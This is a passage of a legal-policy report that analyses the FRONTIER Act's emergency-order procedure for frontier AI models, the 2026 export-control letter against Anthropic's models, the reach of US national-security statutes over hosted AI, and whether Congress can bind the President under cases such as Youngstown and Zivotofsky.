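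The public learns less, because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for national security and trade secrets, but not provisional orders. If the Secretary had lifted a provisional order against Anthropic on June 30, the written reasons for lifting it would have become public, which is more than the government had released by December. But if the Secretary had let the same order lapse, the Secretary would not have had to publish anything. Congress should require publication of provisional orders within a week. The redactions would protect any secrets, and the delay would give the company time to fix a flaw before others read about it.

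### "Including the President"

Subsection (l) makes section 8 the only way any federal official, "including the President", may limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule covers any action with that "purpose or effect", so officials could not avoid it by ordering a cloud provider to cut off a model's servers. Other statutes do not authorize such an action unless they expressly refer to section 8. An action that breaks the rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue to stop it.

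The developer could bring that lawsuit at once, because the ban on early review applies only to provisional orders and an is-informed letter is not one. Officials therefore have a reason to follow the procedure, since a provisional order keeps them out of court for up to 45 days, while a letter could bring them before a judge the next morning.

Congress used a similar device in surveillance law in 1978, but whether it can bind the President in this field is a constitutional question. Even if it can, subsection (l) does not remove the White House from the decision. The President can tell the Secretary to issue an order and dismiss a Secretary who refuses. But the subsection requires an official to sign a finding, send it to Congress and eventually defend it. A Secretary who would make a phone call for the President may still refuse to sign a false statement about a risk to 50 lives.

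The clause could also cause trouble in a real emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a hypothetical dangerous model of unknown origin. The FBI would investigate, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help the victims, and the Pentagon might become involved. The bill makes Commerce the only agency that can act against the model on catastrophic-risk grounds, but sets no rules for working with the others. The concern is reasonable, although the clause protects only a "frontier developer's" own work on a model. It probably would not stop the FBI from shutting down a copy running on stolen computers, but it is less clear whether it would block a raid on the developer's own data centre.

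### Wording that would close the gaps

The text of the bill is still changing. On November 19, Trahan released a revised summary under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full revised text was not yet public ten days later. The wording proposed below was written for this report and does not come from any bill.

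Subsection (l) applies only when officials act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The House members who wrote to Lutnick believed BIS had relied on the risk of "military intelligence end use". If officials gave that reason again, they would argue that section 8 did not apply. A company could cite evidence, such as Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon, that the real reason was catastrophic risk, but it would have to prove what officials were thinking.

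The threshold makes this worse. An official who calls a model catastrophic must follow section 8, while one who calls it merely serious can still try the export laws. The less danger officials claim, the fewer rules they have to follow. Congress could define the exclusive procedure by the kind of reason instead of its severity:

> No federal officer, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because of its capabilities or the failure of its safeguards, except under this section. A court shall decide the true reason for a restriction from all the evidence. This section does not prevent officials from denying a model to a named foreign person or to a foreign military or intelligence service, or from interrupting an attack under way.

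The June letter would not fit the exception for named foreigners, because it covered all foreigners. This change would slow officials more than any of the others. They would have no quick way to restrict a model that threatened $900 million in damage, and might have to wait for Congress. Congress could reduce such delays by lowering the threshold for provisional orders to the one in the Kill Switch Act, ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

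The definition of "imminent" needs a time limit that applies to the harm. A simple limit would not work for open models, because publishing the weights may take a minute and the resulting attack may come a year later. The definition could cover both:

> A catastrophic risk is imminent if the harm is substantially likely to occur within 60 days, or if someone is substantially likely to take a step within that time, such as publishing the model's weights, that would leave no practical way to prevent the harm.

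Officials would have to estimate when the harm might happen, which could take testers a few hours or a few days, but they could start with a rough estimate in a provisional order. The change would also stop officials from acting early against a slowly growing danger. This is a real loss, but Congress or an agency using ordinary rulemaking would have time to deal with such a danger.

Renewals have no limit. Each one requires a new finding based on current facts, but those facts can be the same as before. The company gets no new hearing either, because the right to a hearing applies only to provisional orders. It can only sue or ask the Secretary to lift the order. The Energy Department has kept ageing power plants open with one 90-day emergency order after another, so this is not a fanciful worry. A judge could take over after the first renewal:

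> The Secretary may renew a final order once. After that, the order ends unless the district court extends it. Each extension may last up to 90 days and requires proof that the danger continues and that no narrower restriction would contain it.

This would not slow the initial response. A provisional order, a final order and one renewal can last 225 days in total, which is long enough to prepare a court case.

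Moving the hearing to a different official would do little to separate accuser from judge. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, so the President could dismiss the new decider too. A federal judge has tenure for life. Congress could repeal the ban on early review and require the government to go to court:

> Within 14 days after serving a provisional order, the Secretary shall ask the district court to confirm it, and shall prove that the risk more likely than not exists. The order ends on day 28 unless the court has confirmed it. The court may extend that date once, by 14 days, and may examine classified evidence in private.

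The government could still stop a model immediately. Afterwards, the people studying the danger would also have to help write a court filing, and a slow or mistaken judge could let a justified order lapse. In the June case, the government's filing would have been due on June 26, and the order would have ended by July 10 without a ruling or an extension. Anthropic would probably have had its models back before the judge ruled, but it would have seen the government's case within two weeks. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception for brief government actions that are likely to happen again.

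A later statute could also undo the limits by accident. Subsection (l) tries to prevent this by requiring other laws to refer to section 8 expressly, but one Congress cannot bind the next. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court said that a later Congress can override such a requirement by implication. If a future defence bill let the Pentagon restrict "any AI system" despite any other law, a court could well find that it had overridden section 8. No wording can fully prevent that, but Congress can make an accident less likely by putting a reminder in the laws that officials are most tempted to use. The Export Control Reform Act could include this sentence:

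> Nothing in this Act authorizes a restriction on a frontier model that section 8 of the FRONTIER Act forbids.

Anyone amending the export law later would then see the limit. Restating it there would not delay action in an emergency, because the rule already applies.

A court could also strike down subsection (l) and leave the rest of section 8 in force. *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that the bill does not say what happens to its limits on state law if a court strikes down the federal duties. The same omission is more dangerous in section 8. Courts normally remove an invalid clause and keep the remainder, so the executive could end up with a new emergency power and all its old ones. Congress could tie the two together:

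> If a final judgment holds that subsection (l) cannot bind the President, the Secretary may issue no new emergency order after the 180th day following that judgment.

A President who challenged the limit would then risk losing the power as well. A serious drawback is that the government might have no clear way to stop a dangerous model after 180 days if Congress failed to pass a replacement.

Finally, section 8 lets the Secretary do nothing, even after an IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk. Incident reports from developers without an IVO go to the Under Secretary, who, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, does not have to pass them on. Congress could require an answer without dictating what it is:

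> Within 72 hours after receiving a referral from an IVO, or an incident report that describes an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary shall issue an emergency order or send the committees named in subsection (i) written reasons for not issuing one.

This deadline would make a reluctant Secretary act sooner, but it could take testers away from an urgent problem to explain a minor one. The deadline would apply to referrals about any company, including one whose chief executive was on good terms with the President.

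## What existing national-security statutes already allow

Subsection (l) would stop officials from using older statutes against a model they considered an imminent catastrophic risk. How much that limits the President depends on what those statutes allow today. They give the executive wide power over goods and data that leave the country, dealings with foreigners, and what the government buys. It is much less certain that they give the executive power over a model that stays on an American server and answers questions.

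### The legal basis of the June letter

When Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on June 16, lawyers could see which legal authority Commerce had relied on. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions, one in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and one in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may notify a company individually that it needs a licence for specific exports. The reason must be an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran. If the company applies for a licence, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

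BIS has usually aimed such letters at sales to particular customers, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter covered every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. The government's best defence is that a narrower order would be easy to evade, because a Chinese officer can open an account from Canada. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful software sold online.

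Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 lets the Secretary of Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies, including by sending a company a letter. But the text of ECRA in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) limits these controls to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Kessler told the House committee that the June letter did not go through interagency review, and nobody has pointed to an earlier identification of frontier models. The four House members raised this problem in June, although the letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo cites the wrong paragraph for the comment requirement, which is in 4817(a)(2)(C).

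Commerce could reasonably rely on another section, 4813(a)(15), which requires the Secretary to maintain a process for notifying companies individually that they need an export licence. That section doesn't require identification or comments, so if it is enough by itself, the missing steps may not matter. But it covers only a licence "to export", so Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

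### Weights, answers and access

ECRA's definition of "export" is open-ended. The term "includes" sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulatory definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), is narrower because it begins "Export means" and then gives a closed list. Because the June letter imposed its requirement under the regulations, Commerce had to satisfy the narrower definition or change it first. Commerce could have changed it without public comment, since Congress exempted export rules from that part of the APA, but ECRA would have required advance notice to two congressional committees.

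A model's weights fit export law best, as Rozenshtein argues. Sending a copy of Fable 5's weights to a data centre in Toronto would be an export whether a court called them software or technology. Showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is a harder case, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code "but not object code". The engineer needs a licence if weights are technology, but not if they are more like object code, which people also can't read.

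The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 treated model weights as technology and created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It required a licence to export them to any country, with exceptions for companies from allied countries, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. If the rule is only unenforced, officials can revive it much faster than they can write a new one.

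But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected almost nobody except Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Commerce seems to have accepted part of that point, since its June 26 letter exempted the company's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

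The model's answers do reach customers. ECRA defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use" of an item, and the regulations use the stricter word "required". Since 2022 the EAR has controlled technology for developing "intrusion software" (programs that defeat a computer's protections), with exceptions for people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign customer a detailed design for such a program, Anthropic might have exported controlled technology, a theory Rozenshtein considers arguable.

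Treating the models' answers as the controlled exports would support a much narrower order than the one Commerce sent. The letter named the two models but did not specify any kind of answer or which controlled items the answers would help someone build. The Harvard essay points out that most of the answers the letter blocked did not exist yet. Most of what Fable 5 wrote for foreigners was presumably ordinary prose and code, which nobody needs a licence to send. An order based on answers could have required Anthropic to block exploit code for foreign users and left the rest of the service running.

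That leaves access to the running model, which is what the letter cut off. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released only when a foreign person inspects something that "reveals" it or receives it in an oral or written exchange. A customer who types a question and reads the reply sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS also said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

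Commerce could answer that a customer can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights through distillation, which involves sending the model a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule exempts object code anyway. This reply is convincing for a customer who asks a few hundred questions about tax law, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of queries. Under the present regulations, Commerce would probably have lost if it had argued that every foreign customer's access was an export.

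The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published software, because Fable 5 was available to the general public. That argument seems weak, since the public could use the model but not copy it. The exemption is far more useful to developers of open models. Once they post weights for anyone to download, the weights generally fall outside the EAR, and the Diffusion Rule expressly excluded them. Export law is therefore weakest against open releases, which nobody can reverse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

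BIS had a fairer option than sending a letter to one company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category, 0Y521, once it had identified the technical features that concerned it. Every developer could then see the threshold, although BIS would still have to show that remote use counts as an export.

### Cloud services and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS has answered questions about cloud computing three times. In January 2009 it wrote that a company renting out computing power was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by BSA, a software trade group, 2023). In 2011 it added that foreign technicians who maintain a cloud provider's servers do not receive a deemed export of the customers' files, though DeButts (2014) notes that giving them other controlled technology could still require a licence. The third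 opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) is the nearest to Anthropic's business and concerns online stores whose customers run an application in the cloud without downloading it.

According to Mayer Brown, companies rely widely on these opinions, which are still on BIS's website. BIS wrote them about ordinary software and did not have in mind a program that can write new exploits for strangers. The agency may change its position, but it left the opinions in place while it threatened a company with penalties for doing what they appear to allow.

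The House had already tried to fill the gap in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. The bill was mainly meant to address hardware, because Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced AI chips can rent them through the cloud, as American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* explains in discussing an earlier version. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the House bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power today. The bill is fair evidence of what lawmakers assumed, but courts give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, and some members may have wanted only to remove doubt about whether BIS already has the power.

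S. 3519, a narrower Senate bill, covers foreign persons from countries such as China who rent computing infrastructure from outside the United States, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. Paying for answers from a finished model isn't renting infrastructure in that sense, so the Senate bill would probably not have authorized the June letter. The House bill might have, if a court accepted that a model is an item covered by the EAR. Congress could therefore give BIS much firmer authority over models while trying to close a loophole for chips, without debating whether BIS should have it.

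### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of challenging the letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond what either ECRA or the emergency economic powers act allows.

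Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. No judge ruled on whether access is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Commerce did not give up its legal theory either. Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" for exports of the models, "including deemed export", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording implies that Anthropic had needed a licence until then. Whatever the strength of its legal position, Commerce also obtained a say over future releases. The earlier letter of June 26 recorded a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols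 and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Developers have good reason not to test the theory by disobeying. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. A wilful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison. In the 2021 edition of the statute, the civil fine for each violation is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS counted each foreign customer as one violation, a company with 1,000 such customers could face $300 million in fines.

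ECRA also contains some limits that apply without a lawsuit. Officials are supposed to consider the economic impact of a control and use it only as far as necessary. The act also states that controls are less effective on items that foreigners can easily get elsewhere, which supports Anthropic's point about the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Judges seldom overturn a decision for fitting poorly with such broad aims. A more practical limit is that the senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand information that Commerce obtains under the act. Meeks holds that position on House Foreign Affairs, so he can ask for what Commerce collected about Fable 5 without the majority's consent. He would need a vote of the full committee to publish anything confidential. Unlike earlier export laws, ECRA has no expiry date, so Congress never has to revisit these powers.

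### Powers that do not depend on an export

Commerce may have relied on a weaker part of ECRA than it needed to. The act also lets the government control Americans' activities relating to "specific" nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons and foreign military intelligence services. Under section 4813(e), the Secretary can notify a company individually that it needs a licence for services that may support the making or use of such weapons, even if nothing leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended the bureau's rules on Americans' activities to military intelligence.

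If officials learned that a model was coaching users through the production of a virus, they could use these provisions and avoid the argument about remote access. The word "specific" should still limit them. Helping an identified weapons program is a clear case, but offering a general chatbot that some unknown person might misuse is not. The list covers cyberattacks only if a foreign military intelligence service is involved, which may explain why Commerce used a different provision in June.

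ECRA also preserves the President's authority under the Arms Export Control Act, which the State Department uses to control weapons. That law covers objects and "defense services", which include help that an American gives a foreigner in using a weapon. To apply the law to a model, the State Department would first have to place the model, or the help it gives, on the United States Munitions List. Listing a commercial chatbot would have some precedent, because the government classified ordinary encryption software as a munition until 1996. Courts cannot review the decision to put an item on the list, so officials could find this route more attractive if Congress closed the others. The Atomic Energy Act separately restricts nuclear weapons design information and could apply to a model's answers on that subject.

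### Emergency economic powers and foreign technology

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the President can declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Most American sanctions are based on this power. IEEPA suits a hosted model better than ECRA does, because a subscription is a transaction whether or not anything is exported. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services, as the Harvard essay notes. BIS warned cloud companies that Treasury might restrict services that BIS did not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

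IEEPA gives the President little authority over a sale by an American developer to an American customer. That limit would not have protected American customers in June, when Anthropic shut out all users because it could not tell which were foreign. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. Another ban on foreign users might therefore leave Americans with access, which would make the ban easier for the government to impose.

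The main limit on IEEPA is the exemption for "informational materials" in section 1702(b)(3), often called the Berman Amendment. It stops the President from using IEEPA to block trade in publications, films, news and similar material in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A chatbot's written answers look like informational material too. But Treasury has long read the exemption to cover works that already exist, not works made to order, and a model writes each answer on request. The Supreme Court has ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the Court would read the act's powers carefully, but the ruling offers little guidance on this exemption.

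The Harvard essay appears to be mistaken in saying that export controls lack this limit. Sections 4813(b) and 4817(b)(4) of ECRA bar Commerce from controlling items that the exemption protects, so Legion could raise the argument against the June letter as well. It is hard to say whether the argument would have succeeded, because the exemption does not protect material controlled under two sections of an older export law, and Congress repealed those sections in 2018. A court would have to decide what that exception means now.

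Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019, lets Commerce prohibit transactions in communications technology supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Commerce can't use the order against Anthropic or OpenAI, but it might use it against a Chinese company that offered Americans a dangerous model online. The order would be less effective against model weights that people had already downloaded. S&P Global reported that the October 2025 letter Huizenga complained about had asked BIS to act under these same powers.

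### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep the military supplied. The act lets the President require a company to put government orders ahead of its other business when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets officials demand information from companies. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which gives Congress a regular chance to add limits.

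In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the information power to require developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, how they protected their weights, and the results of their safety tests. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring these reports every quarter, but it never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order. Critics had argued that a law about military supplies did not authorize general oversight of AI. No court decided the point, so another President could try again without new legislation.

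The power to set priorities raises a different danger, because a priority order can compel a company to serve the government, including over the internet. Amodei said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. But a priority order doesn't ban a company from serving others. To control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the act generally requires the President to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. A finished model is hard to call scarce, since copying it costs almost nothing.

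But computing power is scarce. An official could order a developer to reserve so much of it for government work that the company could not launch its next model on time. The official would not have to mention safety or prohibit any release.

### Excluding a company from government work

The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Both statutes let agencies refuse a supplier when an adversary might sabotage or subvert its products. Each has different legal limits, and courts have so far struck down one designation and upheld the other.

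Neither statute lets officials stop a company from releasing a model to the public. Losing the government as a customer would also do little harm to the largest developers. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annualized revenue was more than $47 billion by May. The greater threat was Hegseth's attempt to make military contractors choose between the government and Anthropic. The ban covered any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A President who could impose such a ban lawfully would have strong leverage over a developer without restricting its models.

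### What an exclusive-means clause would have to cover

Subsection (l) covers all these laws at once instead of naming them, which is a sensible default because a list will always miss something. But the clause applies only to catastrophic risk, so Congress would also have to deal with the statutes one by one. They need different treatment, and switching them all off would do harm.

| Statute | What officials must show | Reach to a model used over the internet | Main limit | What Congress should do |
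|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA, export controls | A risk that justifies controlling an export | Disputed | Remote use may not be an "export" | Name it, and define remote use |
| ECRA, activities of Americans | Support for specific weapons or foreign military intelligence | Yes, without an export | Short list of dangers; cyberattacks mostly missing | Name it separately |
| Arms Export Control Act | The model or its help belongs on the munitions list | Possibly, as a defence service | The State Department must list it first | Name it, and bar the listing of general commercial models |
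| IEEPA, sanctions | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Foreign customers | Informational materials | Name it, but keep sanctions on particular foreigners |
| Executive Order 13873, under IEEPA | A risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Models from companies tied to foreign adversaries | Does not reach American developers | Leave it alone |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Reports and priority service, not a general ban | Restrictions on controlling the civilian market | Keep the reports; forbid its use to delay a release |
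| Procurement exclusion laws | A risk of sabotage or subversion | Government systems | Covers purchasing, not public release | Keep for purchasing; protect contractors' private business |

Even if Congress passes section 8, the question of whether access is an export needs an answer, because companies will otherwise have to guess whether a less serious risk allows BIS to send another letter. A lawsuit may not settle it. A judge could reject a letter like the one in June without deciding the question, either because Commerce skipped the identification process or because a regulation about a few countries cannot support a worldwide ban. A ruling based only on BIS's definition of "release" would last until BIS rewrote the definition. To settle the question, an appeals court or the Supreme Court would have to interpret the word "export" in ECRA itself.

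Congress could settle it sooner with a sentence in ECRA's definitions:

> The use of a model over a network is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer of that model, unless the user can obtain its weights or source code.

BIS could still control exports of model weights and require a licence for a model's answer that contained controlled technology. It could no longer shut off a hosted model by treating every foreign customer's use of it as an export. It would also lose a quick way to stop a Chinese military unit from subscribing to an American model, so Congress would have to leave Treasury free to sanction that unit by name.

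## Whether the Constitution lets Congress bind the President here

Congress could put that sentence into ECRA without raising a serious constitutional question, because it would only narrow a power that it gave the Commerce Department. An exclusive-means clause goes further by barring the President from restricting a model by any other route, even if he believes the Constitution itself gives him the power. A court would have to decide whether he has such a power over a commercial AI model and, if he does, whether Congress may limit it.

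### Congress's power over AI companies

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, engages in interstate commerce when it sells a subscription to a customer in Ohio and in foreign commerce when it sells one to a customer in Toronto. A model that its developer never sells is a harder case. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole affected the national market. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its next product affects national markets more directly. The Court has held that the commerce power does not cover having guns near schools or declining to buy health insurance, but a law about what a huge company does with its main product is well within those limits.

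The exclusive-means clause regulates officials, so it needs another source of authority. Congress may pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its own powers and those of every federal department and officer. Congress uses this authority whenever it creates an agency or tells one how to do its job.

The executive's actions in June also support the case that Congress can bind the President. Commerce's letter to Anthropic relied on ECRA and its regulations, and Trump's order disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Neither Commerce nor Trump claimed in these documents that the Constitution alone lets the President block a model. Mark and Scher, who think a release approval scheme would be lawful, conclude that agencies would need new legislation to run one. One reason is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming an extraordinary power to point to clear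 words in a statute. The doctrine may be less of an obstacle to export controls, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy.

### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills so that the army would not run short of weapons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Later courts have followed Justice Jackson's concurring opinion more closely than the majority opinion.

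Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them. If Congress has authorized an action, the President has all of his own power plus everything Congress can delegate. If Congress has said nothing, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject. He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power exclusively, so that Congress may not legislate on the matter.

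Truman lost on this test because Congress had already provided three procedures and he used none of them. One let the government seize a plant that refused compulsory government orders, another let it condemn property, and the third dealt with strikes that threatened the national economy. Jackson considered it enough that the seizure was inconsistent with these laws. If a clause named the President and forbade any other procedure, a judge would have to infer much less about what Congress meant to prohibit.

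Suppose Congress enacts section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, and Commerce then sends a developer another letter like the one of June 12, saying that the developer's model may cause a catastrophe. Commerce could no longer rely on ECRA, so the government would have to argue that the President can restrict the model on his own authority. To agree, a judge would have to hold that Congress may not legislate about the commercial release of AI models when national security is at stake. That would be strange, because Congress has legislated about trade in dangerous technology for generations, and Commerce relied on one of those laws in June.

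Congress has limited a President's control of trade even during a naval conflict. In 1799, when the United States was fighting an undeclared war with France, Congress let the Navy stop American ships sailing to French ports. The administration told its captains to also stop ships coming from French ports. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court held a captain personally liable to the owners of a ship he had seized under those instructions.

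### The President's best arguments

The government would probably start with the President's role as Commander in Chief. A model that can break into military networks is closer to a weapon than steel is, and an attacker could use it within minutes, whereas a steel strike takes weeks to exhaust the military's supply of weapons. Jackson would have given the President the widest latitude to command the armed forces against the outside world, but he denied that the title makes the President "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

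Truman lost even though American soldiers were fighting a war. A President who feared that an unknown customer might one day misuse a chatbot would have a weaker case. Jackson also rejected a general emergency power. He wrote that the framers knew about emergencies and may have suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Germany between the world wars, where governments suspended individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years.

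The President has a stronger claim to control secret information. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines, lost his job when the Navy refused him a security clearance, mainly because of his criminal record. The Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not second-guess the refusal. It wrote that the President's authority over national security information exists "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Government lawyers quote that line more readily than a later one, which describes judges as reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". No statute gave the board the power to review the refusal, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress or the President would prevail in a conflict.

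*Egan* concerns government secrets, which do not include Fable 5. Anthropic built it with its own staff and money, and the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Even Mark and Scher, who think classifying dangerous AI research is sound policy, cite a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, as their precedent.

But a President could cite *Egan* against the rule in section 8 that lets the company see everything the Secretary relied on, including classified material. The argument would be that Congress cannot make a President show secrets to a company's engineers. Congress could avoid this dispute by letting the government choose whether to show the evidence, perhaps only to a judge and a lawyer with a security clearance, or withdraw the order. Criminal courts have worked in a similar way since 1980. If prosecutors won't release a secret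 that the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charge.

The executive's best precedent is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the President defied a statute and the Supreme Court sided with him. The law allowed American citizens born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to list it for Menachem Zivotofsky because no President had recognized any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the President can recognize foreign governments, and that Congress could not make him contradict himself in a passport. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) suggested that this reasoning could help the executive in later foreign affairs disputes. A government lawyer might argue, for example, that offering a powerful model to Britain or denying it to China is a diplomatic act.

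The decision gives that argument little support. The government had also asked for exclusive presidential control of "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers", and the Court declined to recognize anything so broad. It listed foreign commerce among the subjects that require action by Congress, and said the President is not free of Congress's ordinary checks "merely because foreign affairs are at issue". Chief Justice John Roberts dissented because he thought the Court had given the President too much. He wrote that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. Roberts is still Chief Justice, so a President who relies on *Zivotofsky* can't count on his vote.

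### What the executive has claimed since 2025

Trump has claimed more power than any of these cases give him. Just Security's *Trump's Dictatorial Theory of Presidential Power* collects examples from the first days of his second term. In a proclamation on the southern border, he claimed a constitutional power to set aside immigration rules once the President finds them "ineffective". His order on citizenship did not mention the statutes it contradicted.

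Trump's order on TikTok comes closest to AI. Congress had voted by large majorities to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court had upheld the law. Citing his "unique constitutional responsibility for the national security", Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days and to write to technology companies that they had not violated it.

The essay responds that these documents cite authorities showing that the President has some power in a field, then assume that he may ignore what Congress has enacted there. This criticism is legally correct. In Jackson's terms, the administration treated a shared power as an exclusive one.

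However, the TikTok order also used the executive's power to decide whom to sue or prosecute, which Congress can't easily take away because the Court regards it as a core executive function. So Congress probably cannot order the Attorney General to bring a case against a favoured AI company. It can instead let state attorneys general or injured people sue. A letter promising that the Justice Department will not act does not change the law those plaintiffs would rely on.

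### Which actions the President could defend

The strength of the President's claim depends on what he is trying to do. The table lists his claims from weakest to strongest, assuming a statute forbids each action.

| Action | His best constitutional argument | What Congress can answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model's release to Americans | A general duty to protect the country | Interstate commerce; the steel seizure case | He loses |
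| Cutting off foreign customers | Control of diplomacy | Foreign commerce; *Little v. Barreme* | He probably loses, unless access is part of a negotiation with a foreign government |
| Deciding which models the armed forces buy and use | Command of the armed forces | Control of military spending and rules for the forces | He loses on purchasing, but has a strong claim over what a commander uses in an operation |
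| Stopping an armed attack under way | A duty to repel attacks | The power to declare war | He probably wins |

Military purchasing is a mixed case. Jackson wrote that Congress alone controls how the government spends money on military supplies, so the procurement laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic can bind the Pentagon too. But a law requiring a general to use a particular model in a battle would interfere with command. Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated private business with Anthropic had little to do with military supplies or command, and belongs nearer the top of the table.

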